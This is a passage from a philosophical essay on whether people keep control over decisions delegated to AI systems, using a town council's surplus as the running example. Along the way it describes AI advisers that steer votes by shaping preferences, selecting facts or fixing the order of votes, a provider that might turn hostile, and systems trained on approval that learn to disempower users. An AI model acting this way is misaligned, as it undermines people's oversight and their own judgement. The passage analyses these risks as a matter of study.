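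Human delegates have always had such powers. A town clerk could have stolen the surplus at any time, but auditors would probably have noticed and the clerk would have gone to prison, so only someone with very unusual motives would have tried. In Ingham and Lovett's account of popular control, too, the officials citizens cannot restrain are those who do not care about losing office or going to prison, and in ordinary circumstances we may ignore that possibility. We can't ignore it with an AI system, whose goals may give no weight to dismissal or punishment. The council would have to rely more on blocking or reversing the system's actions, and some actions, such as demolishing a school, cannot be reversed.

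One solution is to have a capable system only study the town's needs and propose a payment, while a much simpler program counts the members' votes and instructs the bank. The payment would then follow the vote whatever the first system's goals were. This arrangement is slower and loses some of the system's advantages, such as being able to move money at night when a water main bursts.

The safer arrangement may also satisfy the council less often. Suppose a provider with an override currently makes the payments the members want 99% of the time, while a system under their secure control does so 85% of the time because it makes more mistakes. Over a hundred payments, the members would expect one wrong payment from the provider and fifteen from the system they control. Even with a 10% chance that the provider would turn hostile at the start and misdirect every payment, they would expect only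 about eleven wrong payments from it. Some councils would reasonably choose the provider. Pettit would say that they still had a complaint about its power, separate from their worry about how likely it was to use it, and that seems right. But that complaint does not have to outweigh fifteen wrong payments, especially if the payments are small and the council can leave when the contract ends.

Being able to leave is a protection. Ingham and Lovett argue that an employer in a perfectly competitive labour market could not dominate employees, because they would move to another employer who paid the same. A provider that could be replaced within a day would have similarly little power over the council. In practice, years of records in one firm's format, or staff who know only one system, would make leaving expensive, just as the difficulty of finding another job keeps most employees where they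 are.

A capable delegate could therefore pass the test for particular decisions, if other people could stop or undo what it did and it could not prevent them from doing so. It is much less likely to pass if it also supplies the facts the council votes on. Pettit counts both removing an option and misrepresenting it as interference. Even without access to the bank, a system would have power over the payment if it could call a sound bridge unsafe whenever its goals favoured roads. The members could limit this power by sending their own engineer to the bridge, but they would need to know which of the system's many reports to check.

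## When the AI shapes the preferences it follows

A system with no access to the bank account can still determine where the money goes if it determines what the members want. Suppose only roads and clinics remain as options. Four members, including Ruth, lean towards roads, and three lean towards clinics. The council's AI adviser favours clinics. It talks to Ruth on Monday, she changes her mind, and on Tuesday the council votes four to three for clinics. A simple program counts the votes and pays the clinics.

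The council passes the simple test. If a majority had wanted roads, roads would have got the money. With two equally likely preferences, the outcome carries the full 1 bit of information about what the council wants, and the match is 100%. The council also passes the strengthened test, which varies what other parties want, as long as none of them can interfere with the votes or the payment. To see why, write A for the use that the adviser favours, L for the members' earlier leanings, and g for the way the two combine:

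P = g(A, L), F = P.

When we set P by intervention, we replace the first equation with a constant. The adviser has an effect only through that equation, so the test removes the adviser's influence and cannot detect it.

A single changed mind matters more when the vote is close. Suppose the adviser has a 10% chance of winning over each member who leans towards roads, independently of the others. It has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of overturning a majority of four to three. If the council leaned six to one, the adviser would need to win over three members and would succeed less than 2% of the time.

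### Changing the adviser's aims

A second counterfactual exposes the adviser. Instead of changing what the council wants, we change what the adviser favours and see whether the outcome changes:

F = clinics under do(A = clinics), F = roads under do(A = roads).

Both statements are true, because an adviser that favoured roads would have left Ruth as she was. The adviser also scores 1 bit on this aims test. The council and the adviser can both have perfect scores because the adviser influences the payment through the council's preference. A high score for the council therefore does not rule out strong influence by others.

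Honest advice also fails the aims test. Suppose the adviser persuaded Ruth by showing her that clinic waiting times had doubled, which was true and new to her. If it had favoured roads, it would have shown her a report on the bridge instead. The test result would be the same if the adviser had invented the waiting times. A nurse who changes a member's vote by speaking at a public meeting would also fail, since she would have said something else if she had cared more about roads. Good advice affects decisions, and what people advise usually depends in part on what they care about.

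A narrower version of the test holds the facts fixed and applies only to advisers that claim to be neutral. An adviser passes if one with different aims would have given Ruth the same report about the same bridge and the same waiting lists. A good inspector passes because her report depends only on the bridge. The council's adviser told Ruth only true things, but it fails because its aims determined which ones she heard. The nurse would also fail, but nobody took her for a neutral source. This version detects advocacy presented as information, but it doesn't determine how far an open advocate may go.

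### Influence without an aim

The aims test also misses unintended influence. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their own values after each. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text setting out the considerations. The researchers instructed the models to help participants think without promoting any values or recommending a decision.

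After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones. Compared with the readers, their weighting shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. The shift had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. How favourably participants rated the AI did not reliably predict how much their weighting shifted, so a member's impression of an adviser may be a poor guide to its influence on her.

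The conversations in the experiment took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time might explain some of the effect. The researchers also did not score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift in reported values changed any decisions. If it did, changing the adviser's aims would not reveal the effect, because the models had no assigned aim to change. We would have to compare the conversation with a different source of information or with none.

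A system can affect a choice without discussing the options. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a box containing $1 and a second box containing either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only the second. The researchers told some of them that an AI had already predicted their choice and that the second box contained $3 only if it had predicted that they would leave the first. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 41% of this group took only the second box, compared with 26% of those who believed that a random wheel had filled it. In a larger experiment, the figures were 42 to 45% and 15%.

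No AI had made any predictions. Participants rarely gave a preference for one option as the reason for their choice, and Naito and Shirado think the supposed prediction changed how people reasoned rather than what they wanted. In hypothetical scenarios, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the effect is not specific to AI. A council might still be wise to vote before seeing its system's prediction of how members will vote.

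### Plum, Ernie and Sally

Philosophers have long discussed people whose wishes someone else arranged, mainly to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists usually set conditions for being free and responsible, for example that a person's thinking must respond to reasons. Their critics then describe someone who meets those conditions only because a manipulator made sure of it.

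Derk Pereboom's best-known argument uses four versions of Professor Plum, who kills someone called White. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, describes them as follows:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain states so that he reasons more selfishly than he otherwise would, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at birth so that he will often reason selfishly.
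3. Plum's community encourages selfish reasoning, and he learns it there.
4. Plum has no unusual upbringing, but determinism is true and earlier events cause him to make the same decision.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no case differs from the next in a morally relevant way. If so, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, even though he is like anyone else in a deterministic world there.

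Mele's zygote argument uses only one case. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie, knowing that he will cause the event by something he does. Her work is finished before Ernie has a mind, so she never interferes with it.

De Marco and Cyr say in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that these arguments share a pattern: the manipulated person is not responsible and does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so ordinary people in such a world are not responsible either. Those who take a hard line reply that the manipulated person is responsible, while those who take a soft line look for a relevant difference between the two people. McKenna, who takes the hard line,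 goes through Pereboom's series of cases backwards. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and if neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, that person should be undecided about the manipulated Plum as well.

We can leave determinism aside, because the cases also support a smaller claim that matters more here. Plum acts on his own wishes in all four versions, and presumably he would have spared White if he had wanted to. If he lacks control when neuroscientists produce those wishes, the simple test is wrong about him, whatever we conclude about the fourth case. An AI adviser that writes a council's briefings for years is probably more like Plum's community than the neuroscientists, and people's intuitions about the community case are much less firm.

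According to soft-line replies, the difference lies either in the manipulator or in the victim's history. In another of Mele's cases, Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Most people would excuse Sally but not Chuck, who deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty when he was younger. Since their present values are alike, how they acquired those values seems to matter.

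The psychologists' intentions may matter less. De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, who undergoes a similar change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If she is no more responsible than Sally, the excuse cannot depend on a manipulator. This helps explain why the aims test is incomplete. Sally and Natalie have lost the same thing, even though the psychologists may have gained control over what Sally does and a storm controls nothing. An adviser without aims could likewise weaken the council's control without anyone else gaining any.

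Turyn offers a newer soft-line reply. A fragile glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping "masks" its fragility by keeping it from breaking when it otherwise would. He argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, whereas determinism masks nothing. Masking comes in degrees, so it suits persuasion better than an all-or-nothing condition does. A briefing that buries the bridge report partly masks Ruth's ability to respond to it, while an honest adviser who puts the report on her desk lets her use that ability.

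But on Turyn's account, a mask does not excuse people who are responsible for it. A paramedic who handcuffs himself to a streetlight so that he cannot save someone is still to blame when the person dies. A council that carelessly bought a manipulative adviser would also be to blame. That seems right about blame, but the council members would still not control today's vote, just as the handcuffed paramedic cannot save the person.

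Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that direct manipulation changes the process so much that the victim does not exercise intentional agency. This is hard to apply to Ruth, who read a briefing, thought about it and voted, even if it is right about Plum.

### Endorsing the influence afterwards

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is a similar historical reply. It requires people to have taken responsibility for the mechanism from which they act. On the morning of the killing, Sally can hardly have taken responsibility for a way of thinking that the psychologists installed overnight.

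But suppose Sally learns a year later what the psychologists did and accepts, on good evidence, that she must still answer for her choices. She has then taken responsibility for the implanted mechanism, which makes it her own. Ownership therefore rules out a manipulated mechanism only until the person accepts it. This may be the right result for responsibility, since Sally can hardly use the psychologists as an excuse for the rest of her life. It is less convincing for control, because she assesses the new values using those same values.

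Ruth's case is harder still for the condition, which doesn't exclude the adviser's influence even at the start. The adviser changed her mind through reading and deliberation, a mechanism she took responsibility for long before she met the adviser. A critic could describe the mechanism more narrowly, as deliberation on material the adviser selects, and say she never took responsibility for that. But Fischer and Ravizza have no rule that favours this description. And if Ruth found out how the adviser had selected the material and said she was glad it had done so, she would own the narrower mechanism too.

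According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has since suggested that our intuitions about manipulated people concern their autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. Given this distinction, the council members can be answerable to residents for funding the clinics even if the adviser largely determined what they wanted. Ownership helps settle whom the residents may blame, but we need another condition to decide whether the members governed their own choice.

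### The earlier self and the later self

If endorsement afterwards proves too little, we could ask instead whether the members would have accepted the change beforehand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed that both answers can mislead, by comparing eight possible goals for an AI system that can change what its users want. Until then, designers had mostly assumed that preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues replaced the usual single reward function, which measures how well things are going, with a family of them, one for each state of mind a person might come to have. On their definition, an AI system influences someone if that person's states of mind develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing.

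In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. The table gives all eight goals and the weakness they found in each.

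| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward bad influence |
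| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as the AI changes no preferences | May permit little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designers consider correct | Designers have to know which one is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

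Carroll and colleagues compared recommender systems that learn from clicks to real-time reward, and compared the usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of finished answers, to final reward. Relying on a person's initial preferences is not a safe alternative. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. Relying on initial preferences can even change what a person wants. For example, Derek most wants to be a poet, so a system that serves this ambition encourages him, but once he is a poet he hates the life.

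The council's earlier majority would reject the adviser's influence because it wanted roads, and the later majority would approve because it wants clinics. Unambiguous desirability would permit the conversation with Ruth only if both majorities thought it at least as good as silence. (The condition has the same form as Turner's non-obstruction, with the person's possible states of mind in place of possible goals.) The adviser would therefore have to say nothing, even if the members preferred roads only because they had misread the figures. Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of a state of mind, so their definition of influence includes correcting a mistake as well as causing one.

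They also observe that one can make the influence on Bob seem welcome without changing any of the numbers, for example by replacing the conspiracy theories in the story with a kind of music he expects to hate but comes to love. Every conditional about what Bob would prefer, and when, stays the same, so no test that uses only those conditionals can separate good influence from bad. We also have to know something about how the influence works. This is a more serious problem for a counterfactual account of control than any single example.

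### Preferences that form in the asking

Comparing an earlier council with a later one assumes that the earlier council had a definite preference to begin with. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that people often form their preferences while acting, using tools and answering questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it, but not when told the equivalent figure for deaths. If the clerk asked members in the first straw poll which use would save the most lives, the question may have helped create the four to three lean that the adviser later reversed.

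Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and values. This suggests a way to judge some kinds of influence. Suppose Ruth wanted roads because she wanted to prevent deaths, and the adviser showed her that the waiting lists were causing more deaths than the bridge was likely to. Her practical goal changed but her value did not, so she can use that value to judge the change. She can't do this if the adviser made her care less about deaths. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that even a short, apparently neutral conversation can temporarily change the values a person would use to judge the influence.

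Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should keep the development of people's values coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering under uncertainty. This improves on Carroll and colleagues' eight goals because it considers how preferences change as well as who is satisfied. But "protected from manipulation" assumes the distinction we are looking for, and the other criteria can conflict. For instance, a party member who learns that her party has misled her for years may be better informed, but her values may be much less coherent for a while.

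The endorsement criterion is more useful if people endorse the method of influence rather than the result. Before the debate, we cannot expect Ruth to agree to want clinics, but she can agree that the adviser may correct her figures and may not hide reports from her. Afterwards, she can check what it did against those terms. The earlier and later Ruth may agree on this even though they disagree about the surplus. Before his conversion, Bob would not have accepted the method used on him, and Sally would never have accepted the one used on her. This criterion may still fail to protect people who have never thought about which kinds of influence they would accept.

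### When information persuades

Most people would consider rational persuasion legitimate, because giving Ruth facts and arguments respects her judgement in a way that threats, flattery and lies do not. Recent experiments on AI persuasion show that a conversation can look like rational persuasion but lack what makes it valuable.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A conversation typically lasted fourteen minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Current AI models, instructed to persuade by providing information, had a larger effect than every group of humans:

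| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group. If those rates applied independently to the four members who lean towards roads, an AI adviser would win over at least one of them 93% of the time, and a human adviser 67 to 81% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because some participants would have changed their minds anyway, and councillors with public commitments may be harder to move than paid survey participants. Still, the calculation shows that human advisers could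 also swing such a close vote quite often.

The AI was no longer more persuasive than the debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as they did. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up, so they could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones.

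Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible explanations. Each additional claim might add a little support, or might make people more likely to hear the argument that matters to them. People might also treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. This last explanation would be the most worrying, because the quality of the arguments would hardly matter.

Whichever explanation is right, persuasion is rational only if bad reasons would have been less persuasive. For Ruth, the relevant conditional is:

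(waiting times have not doubled) > Ruth does not change her mind.

The conditional could be true because Ruth would notice a false claim or because the adviser would never make one. The experiments suggest that we should not rely much on Ruth to notice, at least when she hears dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour and cannot check them. An honest adviser could make the conditional true, but then her judgement would be sound only because the adviser was honest. A council that limited its adviser to a few claims at a time, with a source for each, would lose some information but give its members a better chance to check.

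Disclosure is another common proposal. Telling people that the adviser is a machine is not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a writing assistant biased towards one side of a debate. Most participants did not notice its influence, and warnings did not reduce it. Disclosing what an adviser favours and what it left out may be more useful, because Ruth could then ask the road engineer for the rest. This works by sending her to another source, so it does little if she has none or has to vote within the hour.

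Much of the persuasion fades with time. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. This is reassuring about lasting opinions, but less so about decisions that cannot be undone. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but the charity had already received the money. A council also votes on its surplus only once, so it can fund a fifty-year building because of a change of mind that lasts a week. A delay between the last conversation and the vote would help, although nobody knows how long it would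 have to be.

### Approval and regret

Data from real conversations, outside experiments, can help show whether people's own approval can identify bad influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest might come to believe it is only scrubland, yield to pressure to put economic needs first, or send an AI-written comment that does not express their view.

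Transcripts rarely show what people truly value, so the study mostly measured the potential for such harm. For value judgements, it rated the potential as severe if, for example, someone systematically left moral questions to the AI. Each of the three kinds of severe potential appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

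Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found that people had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that their own words suggested were out of line with their values in 0.018%. They found no case of someone demonstrably making an inauthentic value judgement. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about, and those who do may not return to tell the AI. The ratings were also approximate. Another Claude model made them, and over 95% were within one level of a human's on a scale with only four levels.

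Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Immediate approval is therefore a poor test of legitimate influence, and a system trained to maximise it could learn to disempower users. Regret is better evidence, but people can feel it only if they keep some standard that the influence did not change. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might also reflect a real wish to defer, which is not disempowering in itself.

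A council could protect itself by hearing from several advisers with different aims. If one adviser argued for clinics and another for roads, each could expose what the other left out, and changing either adviser's aims would usually affect the vote less. But this works only when the advisers push in different directions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in nearly the same direction, even though they came from three competing companies.

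## Councils, electorates and whole societies

Ruth could swing the council's decision because the other six members split three to three. A single member rarely has that chance. Suppose the council chooses clinics over roads by five votes to two. If any one member had voted differently, clinics would still have won, by either four to three or six to one. The simple test, applied to one person at a time, therefore implies that nobody on the council controls the money.

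The council as a body passes the test, because it would have funded roads if four members had wanted them. But no member could have changed the decision alone, since two would have had to change their minds together. After a unanimous vote, four would have had to. Anyone who applies the test to a group therefore has to specify whether they are changing one person's preference or the majority's.

### Decisive votes

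*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf's measure of a voter's power as the share of all logically possible divisions in which the voter could have changed the outcome by voting differently. With two options, the six members other than Ruth can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Ruth's vote decides the outcome in the 20 where they split three to three, so her power is 20/64, or about 31%. Every other member has the same power.

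The measure can reveal a shift of power even when everyone keeps their vote. Suppose three members start voting however one AI system advises. The system then controls a block of three votes, which decides the result unless the other four members all agree. Its power is 14/16, or 87.5%. Each of the other four is decisive only when the remaining three vote together against the block, so their power falls from 31% to 2/16, or 12.5%.

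These figures assume that every combination of votes is equally likely, as if each member tossed a fair coin. They describe the voting rules and don't account for what the members tend to want. On this assumption, a voter in an electorate of a million and one people has about a one in 1,250 chance of casting a decisive vote. The chance is usually far smaller if most voters lean the same way.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects that such counts ignore part of what voters do. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) gives the example of three people who vote unanimously under majority rule. None of them is decisive, because the other two would have carried the motion anyway. Yet their votes produced the result, which is overdetermined. The paper's measure gives each voter a partial efficacy of two thirds. One way to reach that figure is to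 suppose that one of the three, picked at random, changes sides. Two times in three, that person is not the voter we are assessing, and our voter becomes decisive. By the same reasoning, each of the five members who voted for clinics has an efficacy of four fifths, and the two who voted for roads have none.

This measure suits a resident who wants to know whom to thank for the clinics. The older count is more useful to someone who wants the decision changed, because persuading only one of the five would not change it.

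Abizadeh also concludes, according to *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a short account of his measure, that members of permanent minorities (groups that always lose) would have less voting power than others even if every vote had the same formal weight. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, dispute this with an example. A jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly votes on white supremacy, with all the white voters in favor and all the black voters against. A black voter who switched sides would contribute as much as a white voter does now, and a white voter who switched would achieve as little as a black voter does now, so as individuals they have almost the same power.

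To find a difference, we would have to suppose that if one white voter had voted no, the others would have too, because whatever changed his mind would have changed theirs. That is a backtracking counterfactual, a kind that Ingham and Kolodny reject as a measure of power. By that measure, a man who prayed for rain on exactly the mornings when it was forecast would have power over the weather.

Their reply is convincing about individuals, but it does not remove the minority's complaint. They also mention the possible diagnosis that white voters as a group are always decisive and black voters as a group never are. If our council's five members from the hill always voted against its two from the valley, the result would follow the majority every year and never respond to the valley. We would discover this only by applying the test to each group separately.

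### When the majority goes in a circle

So far the council has always had a majority in favour of one option, but it may not. Suppose everyone ranks parks last, and the members rank the other three uses like this:

- Three members: roads, clinics, schools.
- Two members: clinics, schools, roads.
- Two members: schools, roads, clinics.

Roads beat clinics by five to two, clinics beat schools by five to two, and schools beat roads by four to three. Whatever the system funds, a majority would rather have had something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means there is no Condorcet winner, an option that no majority would exchange for another. We cannot use the four conditionals of the simple test to determine whether this year's payment followed the council's preference, because the council as a whole does not prefer any of the four options.

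Someone still has to arrange how members choose. Suppose there are three possible uses, and the AI system puts two of them to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. The result depends on the order, both when members vote for the option they prefer in each round and when they look ahead to the second round.

| First vote | Winner faces | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members look ahead |
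|---|---|---|---|
| Roads or clinics | Schools | Schools | Clinics |
| Clinics or schools | Roads | Roads | Schools |
| Schools or roads | Clinics | Clinics | Roads |

In the first row, the three members who like roads best can see that roads would lose to schools, which they like much less. If they look ahead, they vote for clinics in the first round, and clinics then beat schools. Foresight changes the winner in every row, but the system can still make any of the three uses win by choosing the order of the votes. It counts every vote correctly and carries out the result, so a member who checked the minutes would find nothing wrong.

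The political scientist William Riker concluded from such cases that "the will of the majority" often refers to nothing. His critics mostly answered that cycles are rare. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, thinks there is good reason to expect them in budgets. If a group sets a single number, such as a tax rate, and each member prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the median member's ideal is a Condorcet winner. But if the members divide a budget among three uses and like compromises, there is almost never a Condorcet winner, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in their preferences would eliminate any that existed.

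To see why, suppose each of our seven members cares mainly about their first choice, and someone proposes an equal division among roads, clinics and schools. The roads and clinics members can outvote this with a plan that gives half to each. The clinics and schools members can then outvote that plan with 60% for clinics and 40% for schools. The schools and roads members can outvote that in turn with 45% for schools and 55% for roads, and this can continue indefinitely because some majority would always gain from a different division.

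A council could be in this position without noticing. Gerry Mackie, one of Riker's critics, pointed to laboratory committees that reached stable decisions. Ingham replies that the researchers had designed those experiments so that no Condorcet winner existed, which means that whatever a committee chose, a majority would have preferred something else.

A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. Ingham reports that any rule for responding to preferences that covers these cases has at least one of three faults: it treats citizens unequally, it sometimes chooses a policy when everyone thinks another is better, or it sometimes drops a policy for another just after the first has gained support against the second. The simple test is whether the outcome would have changed suitably, but when a group is divided, there may be no fully suitable change.

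### Many majorities with control

Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, answers part of the problem by separating having control from using it. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank but knows nothing about monetary policy and has no preferred policy. If the autocrat came to want one, the banker would adopt it for fear of being dismissed. The autocrat therefore has control, just as a rider who lets the horse wander still has control of it. He would have no control if he were in a coma, because he must be able to form a will. Ingham holds that the people likewise control policy if whatever policy they collectively willed would come into force.

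This explains how a council with no view about the surplus can control it, but Ingham sets cycles aside in that paper. He addresses them in *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016), a formal theory of how majorities can have control even when a majority would reject every option for some other one. His book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. For the council, a simple version of the idea is a list of conditionals, one for each majority M and each use x:

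(every member of M puts x first) > x gets the money.

Seven people can form 64 different majorities, so with four uses there are 256 conditionals, one for each pairing of a majority with a use. They can all be true together, because any two majorities share at least one member, and nobody can put two uses first. They are also true of the cyclic council, as long as the system's agenda lets members vote on every use, because if any four members agreed on a first choice, it would win whatever the order of voting. This year no majority agrees on a first choice, so no majority is using the control it has.

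This simple version demands too little of the system. Suppose that whenever no four members shared a first choice, the system held no vote and funded parks, which everyone ranks last. All 256 conditionals would still be true. We might instead require that an option never win if a majority prefers another, but when majority preferences form a cycle, this would exclude every option. A weaker requirement is that the system never fund one use when every member prefers another. That excludes parks but leaves the other three uses, and whoever sets the agenda can still choose among them. This gives the agenda-setter considerable power if the council can divide the budget in countless ways, because four members will then seldom have exactly the same first choice.

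Ingham also considers the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that politicians manufacture the will of the people. Politicians who could do this however they liked would control policy through the people, much as the AI adviser influenced the payment through Ruth. Ingham therefore suggests that the people rule only if they control policy and nobody else controls their will. He sees no reason to expect elites to have that much control where political competition is genuine.

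### Influence or agreement?

How far elected governments respond to majorities is partly an empirical question. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page assembled 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in American federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, measured interest groups' support and opposition, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

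Considered alone, the support of people with median incomes appeared to influence policy, but their preferences had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the affluent. When Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model, the affluent and the interest groups kept substantial influence, while average citizens' influence fell almost to zero. On this account, average citizens often get what they want, but only because more powerful people want it too. They are like the council whose favourite use happens to match a national formula.

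Peter Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, replied that the two income groups tend to rank policies similarly even when they support them to different degrees. Suppose 70% of the affluent and 60% of people with median incomes support one proposal, while 50% and 40% support another. A government that followed the affluent would also follow the other group's priorities. Enns's argument suggests that average citizens may fare better than the statistical model implies. It does not show that they have influence, because the government might not respond if they changed their minds and the affluent did not.

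Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) argues that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin, and that their model explains very little of the variation in which proposals succeed. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one the government is following.

*When Do the Rich Win?*, by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), therefore focused on disagreements. Majorities of the two groups wanted different results on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and people with median incomes on 47%. This is the right approach, but a nearly even record does not prove equal influence. Most proposals fail, and even those that about 80% of the public supported succeeded only 43% of the time in Gilens and Page's data. The group opposing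 a change will therefore usually win, whatever its influence, so the record depends partly on how often each group opposed the change.

Nobody in this debate could change what citizens wanted and observe what the government did in response. The replies make it doubtful that average citizens have almost no influence, but do not establish how much influence citizens have. Gilens and Page's warning against measuring influence by whether policy matches what citizens want still holds despite the criticism.

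### Serving people because they are needed

Elections are only one reason governments do what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. That reason disappears if AI systems replace people in most of their roles.

People earn money by working, and their spending shows firms what they want. About 60% of American GDP is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did the work instead, most of the money now paid to workers would by default go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

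States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and has less need to listen to its citizens. Cultures have also depended on people, because ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities failed. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human believers.

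A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. A government could tax AI companies and distribute the money to people who have lost their jobs. But those people would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

The argument is about what keeps the simple test's conditionals true. A council whose residents pay nearly all its taxes has reason to listen to them even between elections, because it would lose revenue if they left. If one automated data centre paid most of the taxes, the council would have more reason to listen to the data centre's owner. Kulveit and colleagues think voting could continue while high-level decisions became disconnected from citizens and even from politicians.

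David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, put the point this way in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He also warned that owning the economy might not protect people. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

The evidence for this argument is historical and indirect. Oil states give it some support, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that helped create them. Being needed has not guaranteed people decent treatment either, since slave owners needed their slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies that depended on people have done terrible things to them, and claim only that this dependence left people some influence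 and limited how badly such societies could fail them.

### When every delegate obeys

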